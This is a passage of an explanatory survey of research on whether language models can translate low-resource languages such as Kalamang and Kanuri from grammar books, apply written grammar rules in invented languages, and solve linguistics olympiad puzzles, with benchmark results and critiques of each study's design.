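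The result for retrieved pairs suggests that this is partly because the model has to find the few relevant lines in a prompt of 100,000 tokens. Aycock and colleagues note that models get worse at this as prompts get longer. They also suggest that lists of sentence pairs look more like the data developers use to train models to follow instructions than grammar explanations do. If either explanation is right, the model fails partly because it has trouble finding and using the rules, and a better method might fix that. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) is one of several later attempts to train models to use such material.

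### A small translation model does about as well

If the useful part of the book is its sentence pairs, an ordinary translation system should also be able to learn from them. Aycock and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning NLLB, a 1.3-billion-parameter translation model from Meta that covers about 200 languages, on the book's roughly 1,200 sentence pairs. The fine-tuning took one hour on a single graphics processor.

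NLLB scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini with the whole book, and 28.6 translating into English, about six points worse than Gemini. Adding the 400 training pairs raised NLLB's scores to 38.7 and 36.9. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemini on the book's pairs, it did much worse than NLLB, scoring 20.2 and 19.3. They attribute this to the heavy instruction training Gemini had already received.

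So a model doesn't need to be very large or have a very long prompt to translate some Kalamang after seeing about 1,200 sentence pairs. But NLLB had already learned to translate between many other languages, and a model of its size trained only on these pairs would probably be useless.

### Other languages and other tasks

These results come from only one language and 100 short sentences, so Aycock and colleagues repeated the experiment with Nepali and Guarani, two languages that do appear in models' training data. They used a standard test of 1,012 sentences for each.

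For Nepali, the book made almost no difference. Gemini scored 42.5 into Nepali with no book and between 41.8 and 42.6 with various parts of one. Its score into Guarani fell from 26.6 with no book to 22.2 with the whole book and 19.3 with only the explanations, but was 25.8 with the examples. A model that already knows some of a language seems to gain little from a description of it, and can be hindered by a long, mostly irrelevant text.

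*Back to School* (2024) found a similar pattern when it gave GPT-4 Turbo grammar books for 16 languages. According to Shaw and colleagues, the model did better in all but three cases with just the dictionary and parallel sentences than with the full book added. In *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026), adding grammar-book material to the prompt lowered scores for Tuatschin, a variety of Romansh, and for Mandan, a Native American language. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a survey, is more positive, describing translations into English from a dictionary plus a full grammar as "almost usable" for Kalamang, Chuvash and Dogri, with chrF++ scores of 25 to 55. But those scores don't separate the grammar's contribution from the dictionary's.

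Translation may also be the wrong test for a book that linguists wrote for other linguists. Aycock and colleagues tried two tasks that depend more directly on grammar. In the first, Gemini had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a copy with two words swapped or all its words shuffled. Guessing gives 50%, and Gemini scores 99% or 100% on the same task in English. In the second, Gemini was given a Kalamang sentence divided into morphemes, along with its English translation, and had to write the gloss.

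Aycock and colleagues also tried a different form of grammatical information, taken from Grambank, a database of the world's languages that records answers to fixed questions about each one. They turned the entries for Kalamang into a prompt that contained no Kalamang words. The slides for their paper give some of these entries: Kalamang has no articles, its subjects come before their verbs, and it can repeat nouns to change their meaning.

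On both tasks, the examples again worked at least as well as the whole book and far better than the explanations alone. In glossing, the model labelled 45.4% of morphemes correctly with the examples, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with the explanations. Adding the list of features to the examples gave the best results, raising glossing accuracy to 46.1% and accuracy in picking the genuine sentence by up to three percentage points.

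Aycock and colleagues take this as evidence that models can use grammar if it comes in a suitable form and the task calls for it. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the glossing test has only 447 words, so an improvement of 0.7 percentage points is only a few morphemes. The much larger gap between the examples and the explanations is safer to rely on.

### Kanuri, with native speakers as judges

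None of the Kalamang results include judgments from a fluent speaker. Shaw and colleagues wanted such judgments, so they studied Kanuri, a language with about 9.7 million speakers in and around north-eastern Nigeria but little digital text. They scanned a 373-page grammar from 1981, extracted 2,001 parallel sentences from it and added a dictionary. They then wrote two sets of 1,000 English sentences, one using words from the dictionary and the other using health and humanitarian terms, and had native speakers translate them.

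GPT-4.1 translated about 100 sentences from each set twice, once with the dictionary and the full grammar, and once with the dictionary and only the extracted sentences. A linguist who knew almost no Kanuri translated 102 of the dictionary-based sentences using the grammar and the dictionary.

Native speakers judged fluency by comparing each of these translations with a native speaker's version, without seeing the English original, and choosing the more natural one. To test accuracy, native speakers translated both versions back into English, and an English speaker chose the one closer in meaning to the original. The percentages below are doubled, so 100% means the judges chose these translations as often as the native speaker's versions.

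| Dictionary-based sentences | chrF | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with the full grammar | 17.7 | 8.7% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4.1 with parallel sentences | 19.2 | 15.4% | 28.9% |
| Linguist | 19.3 | 11.5% | 26.9% |

The judges rarely preferred the model's Kanuri to the native speakers'. An accuracy of 28.9% means the English speaker preferred it about one time in seven. Some translations were entirely wrong. For example, a sentence advising people to keep away from someone shouting in public was about investigating where meetings take place once it had been translated back into English. The native speakers' versions also had errors after being translated back (a toad became a salamander), but they kept the general meaning.

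On the humanitarian sentences the chrF scores were higher, at 23.4 with the grammar and 24.3 with the parallel sentences. Accuracy was 35.3% with both prompts. The grammar was no more useful here, although Shaw and colleagues had expected it to be because its example sentences cover little of that vocabulary. The full grammar generally did slightly worse than the extracted sentences, but most of the differences are within one standard deviation, so it is safer to say that the grammar didn't help than that it did harm.

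The linguist did about as well as the model with the same book, which makes it harder to conclude that models can't use explanations. If the linguist had done much better, the shortfall would clearly lie with the model. Instead, the result suggests that a grammar and a dictionary may not contain enough for anyone to produce good Kanuri, though a comparison with one linguist working on one language can't settle much. Shaw and colleagues go further and argue that even an ideally rational reader would probably write worse sentences from a grammar and dictionary than from parallel sentences. That seems too strong, at least when the grammar contains the same sentences, because an ideal reader could ignore the rest.

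The study also makes the Kalamang scores look less typical. With the grammar and the sentence pairs, the same model scored 58.2 chrF on Kalamang, but it reached only 32.6 at best on Kanuri sentences from a language course, which are much simpler than the other two sets. Part of the difference probably comes from the reference translations. Shaw and colleagues told their translators to put naturalness above everything else, and a free translation shares fewer characters with a literal one. Even so, a score on 50 short sentences from the same fieldwork as the book is a poor guide to how well a model would translate a conversation or a medical leaflet.

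### Later models

Newer models have not moved far beyond Gemini 1.5's score in the published results. *MiniMax-01* (2025), a report on a Chinese model with a very long context, compares six models from English into Kalamang. Each gets the sentence pairs along with either half of the book or all of it. Meta's *Llama 4* page adds two more. The scores are in chrF:

| Model | No book | Half the book | Whole book |
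|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.9 | 54.3 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.2 | 53.6 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.8 | 53.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.2 | 49.5 | 53.3 |
| Qwen-Long | 16.6 | 48.5 | 45.9 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 6.0 | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | – | 42.2 | 39.7 |

Almost all of the improvement comes with the first half of the book and the sentence pairs. Of the seven models with scores for both half the book and the whole book, three gained two to four points from the second half and the other four gained nothing or got worse. Qwen-Long's score for translating into English fell back almost to its no-book level when it received the whole book.

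In Shaw and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 scored 44.7 with the grammar alone, 56.7 with parallel sentences alone and 58.2 with both. Adding the sentence pairs to the grammar raised the score by 13.5 points, while adding the grammar to the pairs raised it by only 1.5. This matches the pattern Aycock and colleagues found, though GPT-4.1 is a stronger model from a different company. The scores near 60 therefore don't really show what a model can learn from one book.

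### Is Kalamang still unseen?

The experiment is interesting only if the model didn't already know Kalamang, and it is quite possible that its training data included the grammar book or the test sentences. Google argued in its technical report, as quoted by Slator, that a language with fewer than 200 speakers has "virtually no presence on the web", but a language with few speakers can still be well documented online. Visser's book has been free to download since January 2022, under a licence that allows reuse. Its source files are on GitHub, and the thesis version is also free online. The test sentences come from an online dictionary and, as Aycock and colleagues acknowledge, have been public since November 2020.

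MiniMax's developers searched their own pretraining data and found a very small amount of Kalamang-related content. Their model had the lowest score without the book, and they suspect that the other companies' training data contained more Kalamang. That is possible, but a score without the book is only a rough measure of that. In *A Factorial Study*, GPT-4.1 scored 11.3 chrF++ on Kalamang without any material, while Shaw and colleagues measured 16.1 for the same model. Differences in set-up can therefore change a score by about as much as many of the gaps between MiniMax's rivals.

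*A Factorial Study* also tested GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, which scored 12.0 on Kalamang when given no material. GPT-4.1 reached 22.6 on Tuatschin, where the models could draw on related Romansh text. GPT-5.2 could make very little use, unaided, of any Kalamang it had seen in training. The strongest models of late 2026 are several releases newer and may have retained more from training.

Aycock and colleagues argue that prior exposure doesn't affect their conclusions, because they always compare a prompt with the score without the book, which is very low. This argument holds for comparing examples with explanations, since any exposure would be the same for both, but it is weaker for the claim that a model learned Kalamang from the prompt. A person who once skimmed a grammar might be unable to translate a single sentence from memory and still learn the language faster the second time.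 Models could have similar familiarity that a test without the book wouldn't reveal. Only a matched control, trained on everything except the Kalamang material, could rule this out, and nobody has trained one at this scale.

The benchmark also gets less secure as people use it, because papers about it print Kalamang sentences with their translations, including several from the test set, and those papers are online too. *SIEVE* (2026), which trains material like this into a model's weights, left out its sample questions to avoid adding to the leak.

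## Whether models can apply written grammar rules

Removing the explanations from the Kalamang grammar changed Gemini's translations little. Gemini may have been unable to follow a written rule in an unfamiliar language or to find the right one in the book, or it may have needed vocabulary more than grammar. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers have invented languages and given models the relevant rules directly.

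### Translating from rules alone

Petty and colleagues gave models a grammar and a sentence to translate, with no example translations at all, so the models had nothing to imitate. The rules form a synchronous context-free grammar, which builds a sentence in two languages at once. Each rule has a symbol on the left and a pair of expansions on the right, one for each language. Here is a four-rule version of their English and Japanese example:

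1. S → ⟨I VP, *watashi wa* VP⟩
2. VP → ⟨V NP, NP V⟩
3. V → ⟨open, *akemasu*⟩
4. NP → ⟨the box, *hako wo*⟩

S stands for a sentence, VP for a verb phrase, V for a verb and NP for a noun phrase. To translate "I open the box", a reader starts with S. Rule 1 pairs "I" with *watashi wa* and leaves a verb phrase to fill in for both languages. Rule 2 splits that phrase into a verb and a noun phrase, with the verb first in English and last in Japanese. Rules 3 and 4 supply the remaining words, giving *watashi wa hako wo akemasu*. "Context-free" means that a rule applies wherever its left-hand symbol appears, whatever the neighbouring words are.

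The real test used two invented languages with words such as *rofxew*, a verb that translates as *tuvrol*. The grammars had from 25 to nearly 10,000 rules, and the sentences had 3 to 50 words. Each sentence had a known correct translation, so the researchers could count how many the models got exactly right:

| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 96.7% | 97.5% | 4.6% |
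| 117 | 97.9% | 94.6% | 2.9% |
| 837 | 91.2% | 57.5% | 0.8% |
| 4,037 | 75.0% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 6,037 | 68.8% | 2.9% | 0% |
| 8,037 | 48.7% | 1.3% | 0% |

Longer sentences were harder too. GPT-5 got 95% right at five or six words and 73% at around 36 words.

GPT-5 could apply the rules of sentence structure, but lost most of its accuracy looking up words. Every grammar size in the table is 37 more than a round number, which suggests that about 37 rules of sentence structure stayed fixed while the vocabulary grew. GPT-5 usually went wrong by choosing the wrong word from the target language, leaving a word untranslated or omitting one. Models occasionally put an English "the" in the middle of a sentence in the target language. Scoring only whether GPT-5 produced the right set of words, in any order, raises its result on the largest grammar from 48.7% to just 55.8%. It also did about equally well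 whether the target language put the object after the verb, before the verb or at the start of the sentence, although fewer than 1% of the world's languages use that last order (object–verb–subject).

The exact percentages are less reliable than the trend. In a separate run on word order, with nearly the same number of rules and the same pair of word orders, GPT-5 scored 21.2% instead of 48.7%. In a third run, with 10,000 rules, it scored 72.9% when neither language's verbs had endings for person and number. GPT-5-mini scored 68.3% under the same conditions, although it had failed almost completely with 8,037 rules in the main run. Something besides the number of rules must affect the difficulty.

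Adding verb endings to either language cut GPT-5's score to between 40% and 45%, even with only 25 rules. Petty and colleagues conclude that models struggle with such endings, but part of the drop could come from the test items. When only the source language had endings, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini got identical scores at four different grammar sizes, which is unlikely for two models of different strength.

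When the target language used Hebrew letters with vowel marks, the models translated no sentence correctly, even with the smallest grammars. The rules were otherwise the same and every word was in the prompt. The researchers suspect that prior knowledge interferes, with models drifting towards character sequences like those common in their training data.

This study also helps interpret the Kalamang scores, because it shows that a model can score in the forties on chrF++ while getting almost no sentence fully correct. On the largest grammar, GPT-5-mini scored 44.3 chrF++, which is respectable by the standards of the Kalamang benchmark, but got about one sentence in 75 exactly right. Exact match is a harsh test, since one wrong word fails the whole sentence.

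### French and Latin in disguise

A formal grammar leaves nothing to interpret, unlike a grammar book. In *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) used material closer to a grammar book. They enciphered the French and Latin words in English Wikipedia's pages on French and Latin grammar, leaving the English explanations readable. The cipher replaces each letter with another letter or a pair of letters, consistently within each test item, so grammatical patterns survive. For example, if a French plural ends in *-s*, the plural in the new language ends in whatever replaces *s*. They also made a reversed French, in which suffixes become prefixes and word order is reversed, and rewrote the grammar to match.

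GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, received dictionary entries for the words in each item, either alone, with the relevant excerpts from the grammar, or with only the translated examples from those excerpts. Many of the test words never appeared in the examples, so the model had to work out their forms instead of copying them. The items ranged from simple plurals, such as *les coraux* ("the corals"), to phrases such as *les croix que nous avons choisies* ("the crosses that we chose"), where the participle has to agree with an earlier noun.

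Marmonier and colleagues found that the model learned measurably from the explanations, but less so as the grammar became more complex. They then fine-tuned it on worked solutions for the French-based languages. This helped considerably with the kinds of grammar it had practised, but the improvement carried over poorly to the Latin-based languages, which were kept out of the training data. *Speaking of Language* cites the study alongside Aycock and colleagues as a reason to doubt that models can really use a reference grammar. The poor transfer supports that doubt, but the main finding, that the model could learn from the explanations, counts against it.

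One weakness of the design is that only the words are new. GPT-4o-mini was already good at French grammar, and a paragraph about participle agreement might have cued a rule it had already learned. Reversing the language makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. The design also assumes the model is bad at breaking ciphers. The cipher has around 10⁶² keys (about 206 bits), and by Shannon's calculation roughly 65 letters of ordinary prose would be enough to identify the right one. A stronger model given a long excerpt might recognise the text as French.

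### Following instructions for unusual grammars

*Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* tested shorter instructions, such as a word order to adopt or a prefix to add for the past tense. Models had to turn 45 English sentences into glosses for nine invented grammars. Eight of these borrow features from real languages, and the ninth, which the researchers call "hard", combines several rare ones. For "The children played in the park", the correct answer in the hard grammar is

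DEF-ABS-PLUR-child DEF-LOC-SING-park RECPAST-3PLABS-IND-play.

The verb goes last, and the markers for definiteness, case, number and tense become prefixes. In preliminary trials the models struggled when given all the instructions at once, so the researchers had them change one feature at a time.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini all ordered the words perfectly in the two grammars based on Arabic and Welsh, where the verb comes first. Averaged over all the models, the combined error rate for word order and markers ranged from 28% on the Welsh-based grammar to 85% on the hard one. Models made more errors on grammars with rarer word orders, which seems to conflict with the finding that word order didn't affect GPT-5's performance on the context-free grammars. But the correlation was weak (0.29), it pooled strong and weak models, and the grammars with rare word orders also differed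 from the others in other ways.

An optional last step gave the model a summary of the grammar and four example translations. The combined error rate then fell from 54% to 15% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 38% to 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 46% to 35% for GPT-5, but hardly changed for GPT-4o-mini (69% to 68%). This doesn't clearly show that examples matter most, because the step also repeated the rules, and some of the improvement was in labelling, which examples can correct without teaching any grammar. Before the step, Gemini's answer for the sentence about the children in the park already had its nouns and verb in the right order, but with "abs" for ABS and "plur" for PLUR.

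### Finding a rule and applying it

Translating with a grammar book requires finding the rules that matter for a sentence and then applying them. *Read It in Two Steps* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) separates these skills, using grammar rules that each come with relevant example sentences. According to *Reasoning over Grammar* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the earlier paper found that retrieving the right rule was a bottleneck and that models also had trouble with complex rules.

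Zhang and colleagues also rewrote the rules as code. The rule for Kalamang objects could become "if a noun phrase is the object of the verb, add *=at* to its last word". Code has to state when a rule applies and what it changes, which prose leaves the reader to work out. According to *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, the code improved retrieval and translation, but experts had to write it by hand.

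Pei and colleagues wrote 77 grammar rules for Xibe, which has about 30,000 speakers in north-west China, and 82 for Chintang, which has about 5,000 in Nepal. Linguists have annotated collections of sentences in both languages with the grammatical role of every word. Pei and colleagues used these annotations to select the rules each sentence needed, so the model did not have to find them itself.

Take the Xibe sentence *xan be gidame honggon hvlhambi*, "Cover ears while stealing a bell". One version of the prompt simply lists the relevant rules under the dictionary entries. Another turns them into a step-by-step analysis with blanks. It explains that *be* marks *xan* (ear) as an object and that this object belongs to *gidame* (closing), and the model fills in "closing the ears". It then explains that the ending *-me* makes the closing simultaneous with the main action, and that *honggon* (small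 bell) is the object of *hvlhambi* (steal). These are the chrF scores for translation into English:

| Model and language | Dictionary only | With a list of rules | With a step-by-step analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, Xibe | 34.6 | 35.9 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Chintang | 28.8 | 31.6 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, Xibe | 28.3 | 29.0 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, Chintang | 25.3 | 26.5 | 34.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Xibe | 27.4 | 16.1 | 22.7 |
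| Gemma 4 E4B, Chintang | 23.1 | 17.9 | 29.8 |

The list of rules raised the two larger models' scores by 0.7 to 2.8 points but lowered the smallest model's score substantially. The analysis scored higher than the list in every case, with larger gains in Chintang. Another language model rated how much of the meaning each translation kept, on a scale of 0 to 100. Gemma 4 31B's average for Chintang rose from 38 with the dictionary to 43 with the list and 65 with the analysis.

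Unlike the list, the analysis identifies which noun is the object of which verb, although Pei and colleagues describe the two as containing the same linguistic information. This extra information comes from the human annotation of each sentence, and working it out is a large part of what makes an unfamiliar sentence difficult. The gains therefore show that a model can assemble a translation from a correct parse, but they are much weaker evidence that it can work out that parse from general rules. Even with this help, Gemma 4 31B mistranslated at least one intermediate phrase in 82 of 151 Xibe sentences.

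### Training models to use a grammar

Few languages have annotated sentences, so a useful system would need to produce the analysis itself. Pei and colleagues fine-tuned four of the smaller models on completed analyses to test whether they could learn to produce it. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 20.8 on Chintang when given the list of rules. Training on translations alone raised its score to 23.6, and training on translations with analyses raised it to 25.1. The untrained model had scored 31.2 with a correct analysis in the prompt. On Xibe, training with analyses lowered the model's score from 26.7 to 25.8. A further stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn from scores on their own attempts, made little difference.

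The trained models quickly learned the format of the analyses but often got their content wrong. One translated the Xibe sentence about the bell as "He is robbing small bells at the ear." It chose "pressing" instead of "closing" as the meaning of *gidame* and treated the ear as a location. The researchers suggest that the models lack the knowledge to analyse these languages. They add that their reinforcement learning tried only four or eight answers per sentence, which may have been too few to include a correct analysis.

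*Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* drops the model analyses and rewards only the final translation. For each training sentence, the model writes several answers, with unrestricted reasoning before each one. The reward is the translation's chrF score divided by 100, or zero if the output contains no recognisable translation. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely, weighting each answer by how many standard deviations its reward is from the group's average. For example, if four answers receive rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.07, so the weights are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4.

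The prompts contained dictionary entries for each word, a few similar sentence pairs and, where available, two passages from a grammar. Training covered four varieties of Romansh and seven languages with published grammar books. The researchers held out two more Romansh varieties and five unrelated languages: Kalamang, Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin. A model can't do well on these by memorising the training languages, although it may have met some of them in pretraining. The scores below are for Qwen3-4B-Base with all the material in the prompt, on a scale of 0 to 1:

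| Training | Romansh varieties seen in training, into German | English into Kalamang | Average of the five unrelated languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.341 | 0.256 | 0.183 |
| Supervised | 0.602 | 0.286 | 0.092 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.516 | 0.346 | 0.268 |

Supervised training, which teaches the model to reproduce reference translations, worked best for the languages it covered but made the model worse on four of the five unrelated languages. It seems to have made the model memorize the training languages and become worse at using the prompt. Reinforcement learning helped less on Romansh but improved results on all five unrelated languages. That improvement depended on the material in the prompt, since the Kalamang score fell to 0.169 without it. For the Kalamang sentence meaning "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold", the model trained with reinforcement learning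 wrote "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold", while the model with supervised training wrote "Rustam wants to wash his hands".

To find out which materials mattered, the researchers repeated the training, each time leaving one out of both the training and test prompts. The Kalamang score dropped from 0.346 to 0.263 without the dictionary, to 0.273 without the sentence pairs, and only to 0.332 without the grammar passages. The model had mostly learned to make better use of words and examples. The grammar may have had little chance to help, though, because the software chose passages by how much text they shared with the sentence being translated, which is a crude way to find a relevant rule.

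### Turning a grammar book into training data

A grammar can also be a source of new sentences to train on. *A Factorial Study* used software to extract sentence pairs and rules from three grammar books, which gave 399 rules for Kalamang, 144 for Tuatschin and 519 for Mandan. The word lists came from the same books, except that the Mandan grammar had no glossary, so the researchers took its words from a separate dictionary. Gemini 2.5 Flash then replaced a word in a real sentence with another from the dictionary and applied the rules to correct its form. From 400 real sentences this produced up to about 7,700 new pairs. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on 32 versions of these data for each language, varying the type of word replaced, the number of new sentences and whether Gemini had worked from extracted rules or whole sections of the book. These are the chrF++ scores for translation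 into English:

| Language | Training on real pairs | Training on synthetic pairs (average) | Training on synthetic pairs (best) | Grammar sections in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalamang | 12.7 | 14.7 | 21.5 | 27.8 |
| Tuatschin | 26.4 | 25.4 | 31.7 | 23.5 |
| Mandan | 13.1 | 10.4 | 16.4 | 11.2 |

The best results make the method look more effective than it is, since they are the highest of 32 scores. On average, synthetic data helped only with Kalamang, and even for that language, putting sections of the grammar in the prompt worked better than any of the training.

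The approach is also meant to get around models' trouble with applying written rules, but it still relies on Gemini to apply them correctly when making the new sentences, and Gemini's mistakes go into the training data. In some of the Mandan sentences, for example, it attached an ending for transitive verbs to an intransitive verb. With the largest amount of synthetic Mandan data, the trained model started writing grammatical labels instead of English.

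### Are explanations useless?

Aycock and colleagues claimed only that the explanations in a grammar book gave no significant advantage over its examples. The context-free grammars show that models can use explanations, although others have sometimes taken the claim to mean that they can't use them at all. With 837 rules and no examples to copy, GPT-5 translated 91% of sentences correctly. But those rules were complete, unambiguous and in a form that a computer could execute. There is less evidence that models can apply rules written in ordinary prose, and it comes mainly from GPT-4o-mini's results with disguised French and Latin.

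Most of the negative results come from small models, many of them open. Pei and colleagues prompted models of up to 31 billion parameters but trained none above 8 billion, and the reinforcement learning on Kalamang used models of 3 and 4 billion. Model size makes a large difference to this skill. In Petty and colleagues' word-order test, with just 46 rules, GPT-5-nano got 89% of sentences right when both languages used the same order, but only 12% when the verb had to move to the end. It chose the right words for 80% of those sentences but mostly failed to put them in the right order. Gemma 3 12B fell from 37% to zero, while GPT-5 scored over 96% in both cases. A researcher who tested only the two smaller models might have concluded that language models can't follow a written rule about word order.

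Larger models haven't been shown to solve the rest of the problem. GPT-4.1 is far larger than the models in most of these experiments, but when Shaw and colleagues tested it on Kalamang, it did little better with the sentence pairs and the grammar than with the sentence pairs alone. Explanations have helped most when someone had already picked out the relevant rule, made it precise or identified the parts of the sentence it applied to. A grammar book leaves all of that work to the reader. The strongest models in these experiments, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from mid-2025, so we can infer little from the results about how much of that work the best models of late 2026 can do.

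## Working out a language from a few example sentences

In the experiments with written grammars, someone else had already worked out the rules. In linguistics olympiads, school students compete to work out the rules themselves. A typical puzzle gives a few phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations and asks for translations of new ones. The organisers choose little-known languages and make sure each puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, so contestants need no training in linguistics.

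Puzzles of this kind are called Rosetta Stone puzzles. *From Rosetta to Match-Up* (Majmudar, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they make up 45% of the UK olympiad's puzzles. Another 28% are match-ups, which list the translations in scrambled order. Short puzzles can still be hard. One from 2018 has ten sentences in Gilbertese, the language of Kiribati, and contestants at the two lowest levels of the contest averaged 34% and 59% on it.

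### A worked puzzle

Here is a smaller puzzle in an invented language:

| | Invented language | English |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | tamo kelik nupa | The dog sees the bird. |
| 2 | keli tamok nupa | The bird sees the dog. |
| 3 | tamori kelik nupasa | The dogs see the bird. |
| 4 | keli tamorik nupalo | The bird saw the dogs. |
| 5 | sunari tamok hepisalo | The children followed the dog. |

The task is to translate "The children saw the birds."

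In sentences 1 and 2 the dog and the bird change places while *nupa* stays the same, so *nupa* should mean "sees". Two readings of the other words fit both sentences. Either *tamo* means "dog" and *-k* marks the object, or *tamo* means "bird", the object comes first and *-k* marks the subject.

Sentence 3 differs from sentence 1 only in having more than one dog. The new ending *-ri* is on *tamo*, which suggests that *tamo* means "dog", because languages normally mark a plural on the plural noun. Sentence 5 confirms this, since it mentions a dog but no bird and contains *tamo* but not *keli*.

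The verb in sentence 3 also has a new ending, *-sa*, which could mark a plural subject or a plural noun anywhere in the sentence. Sentence 4 has a plural object, "dogs", but no *-sa*, so the ending must mark a plural subject. The verb in sentence 4 ends in *-lo*, which marks the past tense, and *tamorik* shows that *-ri* comes before *-k*. In sentence 5, removing the known endings leaves *suna* for "child" and *hepi* for "follow", and *hepisalo* shows that *-sa* comes before *-lo*.

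The answer is therefore *sunari kelirik nupasalo*. Two of its three words appear nowhere in the puzzle.

The five sentences contain 15 words and 79 letters of the invented language. The solver has used them to work out five stems, four endings, and the order of the words and endings. The solver can now form 144 sentences by combining six subjects (three nouns, each singular or plural), six objects, two verbs and two tenses. Five sentences were enough only because the solver already understood English and expected endings to mark things like number and tense.

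### Early results

Language models were poor at these puzzles until recently. *UNVEILING* (Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2025) reports that models had answered 40–60% of problems correctly in the easier collections, but only about 25% in Linguini, a 2024 set of 160 puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL).

*Can LLMs Solve and Generate Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, on puzzles from the UK linguistics olympiad. On the Advanced-level puzzles about word structure, o1 scored 67%, compared with 50% for Claude 3 Opus and an average of 48% for the students. But the 19 puzzles it solved perfectly came mostly from the lower levels and were mainly in well-documented languages such as Italian, Japanese and Finnish. On a puzzle in Afrihili, a constructed language with few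 texts, o1 scored 48% while students averaged 89%. When it couldn't solve a matching puzzle, it sometimes listed the answers in alphabetical order.

In *Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?*, the blogger yongzx (2025) tested GPT-5 Pro, a stronger OpenAI model, on a problem from that year's contest about Camling, a language of Nepal. Without web access, it got 8 of 98 matching questions right. With web access it did very well, but it had found grammatical tables for the language and, in one part, checked its answers against the official solutions. The blogger concluded that the model had no chance of a gold medal. This informal test used only one problem, written for teams of four, so it is weak evidence of how GPT-5 Pro would have scored in the individual contest.

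### The IOL-AI Challenge

*The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) was a much better test. In the summer of 2026, it gave models the five individual problems from that year's IOL. Members of the olympiad's jury and problem committee uploaded the problems before the contest, while they were still secret, so they could not have been in any model's training data. The problems covered Central Alaskan Yup'ik, Yélî Dnye and Komnzo (both from Papua New Guinea), and Iquito and Sakurabiat (both from South America).

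The project held an open competition in which teams submitted small models that had to run under tight computing limits. The organisers also ran existing models without those limits. They then chose five systems for members of the official jury to grade with the rubrics used for the students. At least two jury members graded each solution without knowing which model had written it. The rubrics gave points for explaining the rules as well as for correct answers.

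The automatic score combines chrF with the percentage of answers that match exactly, by multiplying the two and taking the square root. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, had a chrF of 82.9 and an exact-match rate of 68.1%, which gives √(82.9 × 68.1) ≈ 75.1. Both kinds of score below are out of 100:

| System | Jury | Automatic | Equivalent result for a student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 | Gold medal, fourth place |
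| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 60.5 | 56.4 | Silver medal |
| Best of four mid-size open models | 20.3 | 33.5 | No award |
| Winner of the open competition | 5.9 | 19.8 | Bottom 5% |
| Eleventh in the open competition | 2.5 | 14.6 | Bottom 5% |

The third row overstates what the mid-size models can do, because the organisers used the correct answers to pick the best model for each task.

The International Linguistics Olympiad (2026) reports that the jury awarded 14 gold, 30 silver and 40 bronze medals and 44 honorable mentions among the 255 contestants. The lowest-scoring gold medalist had 70.0 points and the lowest-scoring silver medalist had 58.4. Most countries choose their contestants through national olympiads, so a gold medalist is in the top 6% of an already selected group.

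Other models received only automatic scores. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol scored 52.2, and the best large open models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2, scored about 45. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41.0 and MiniMax M3 scored 10.6. Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, scored 39.8, close to some far larger models. The organisers did not test Anthropic's Fable 5 because using it requires agreeing to data retention.

The gold-medal result is convincing, but the gaps between the top models are less certain, partly because the set has only 14 tasks. Software that repaired badly formatted answers raised Claude's automatic score from 61.0 to 75.1 and left GPT 5.6 Sol's unchanged, so most of the final gap between them came from this repair. On Linguini, a set of 160 older puzzles, Claude scored 43.7, behind Gemini (50.8) and GPT 5.6 Sol (51.5).

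The three models' exact-match rates on Linguini, 27–34%, can't be compared directly with the earlier rate of 25%, so the small difference doesn't necessarily mean there has been little progress since 2024. Sánchez and colleagues appear to have counted a puzzle as correct only if every item in it was right, since all their percentages are multiples of 1/160. Choudhary and colleagues describe the earlier rate as a share of individual items, which is an easier standard.

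### Small models under tight limits

The open competition drew 731 submissions from 46 teams. Each submission had to finish within 30 minutes, without internet access, on one T4, a modest graphics processor with 16 GB of memory. The largest model the organisers could run within these limits had 14 billion parameters. Their best attempt with it scored 9.4, and the winning team scored 19.8 with the same model.

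The winners mostly found better ways to run the model. They turned off a default setting that discourages repeated characters, which are common in these languages. They also generated several answers and replaced the first only when several of the others agreed on an alternative. This voting raised scores by about two points on average. Fine-tuning on past puzzles did not help.

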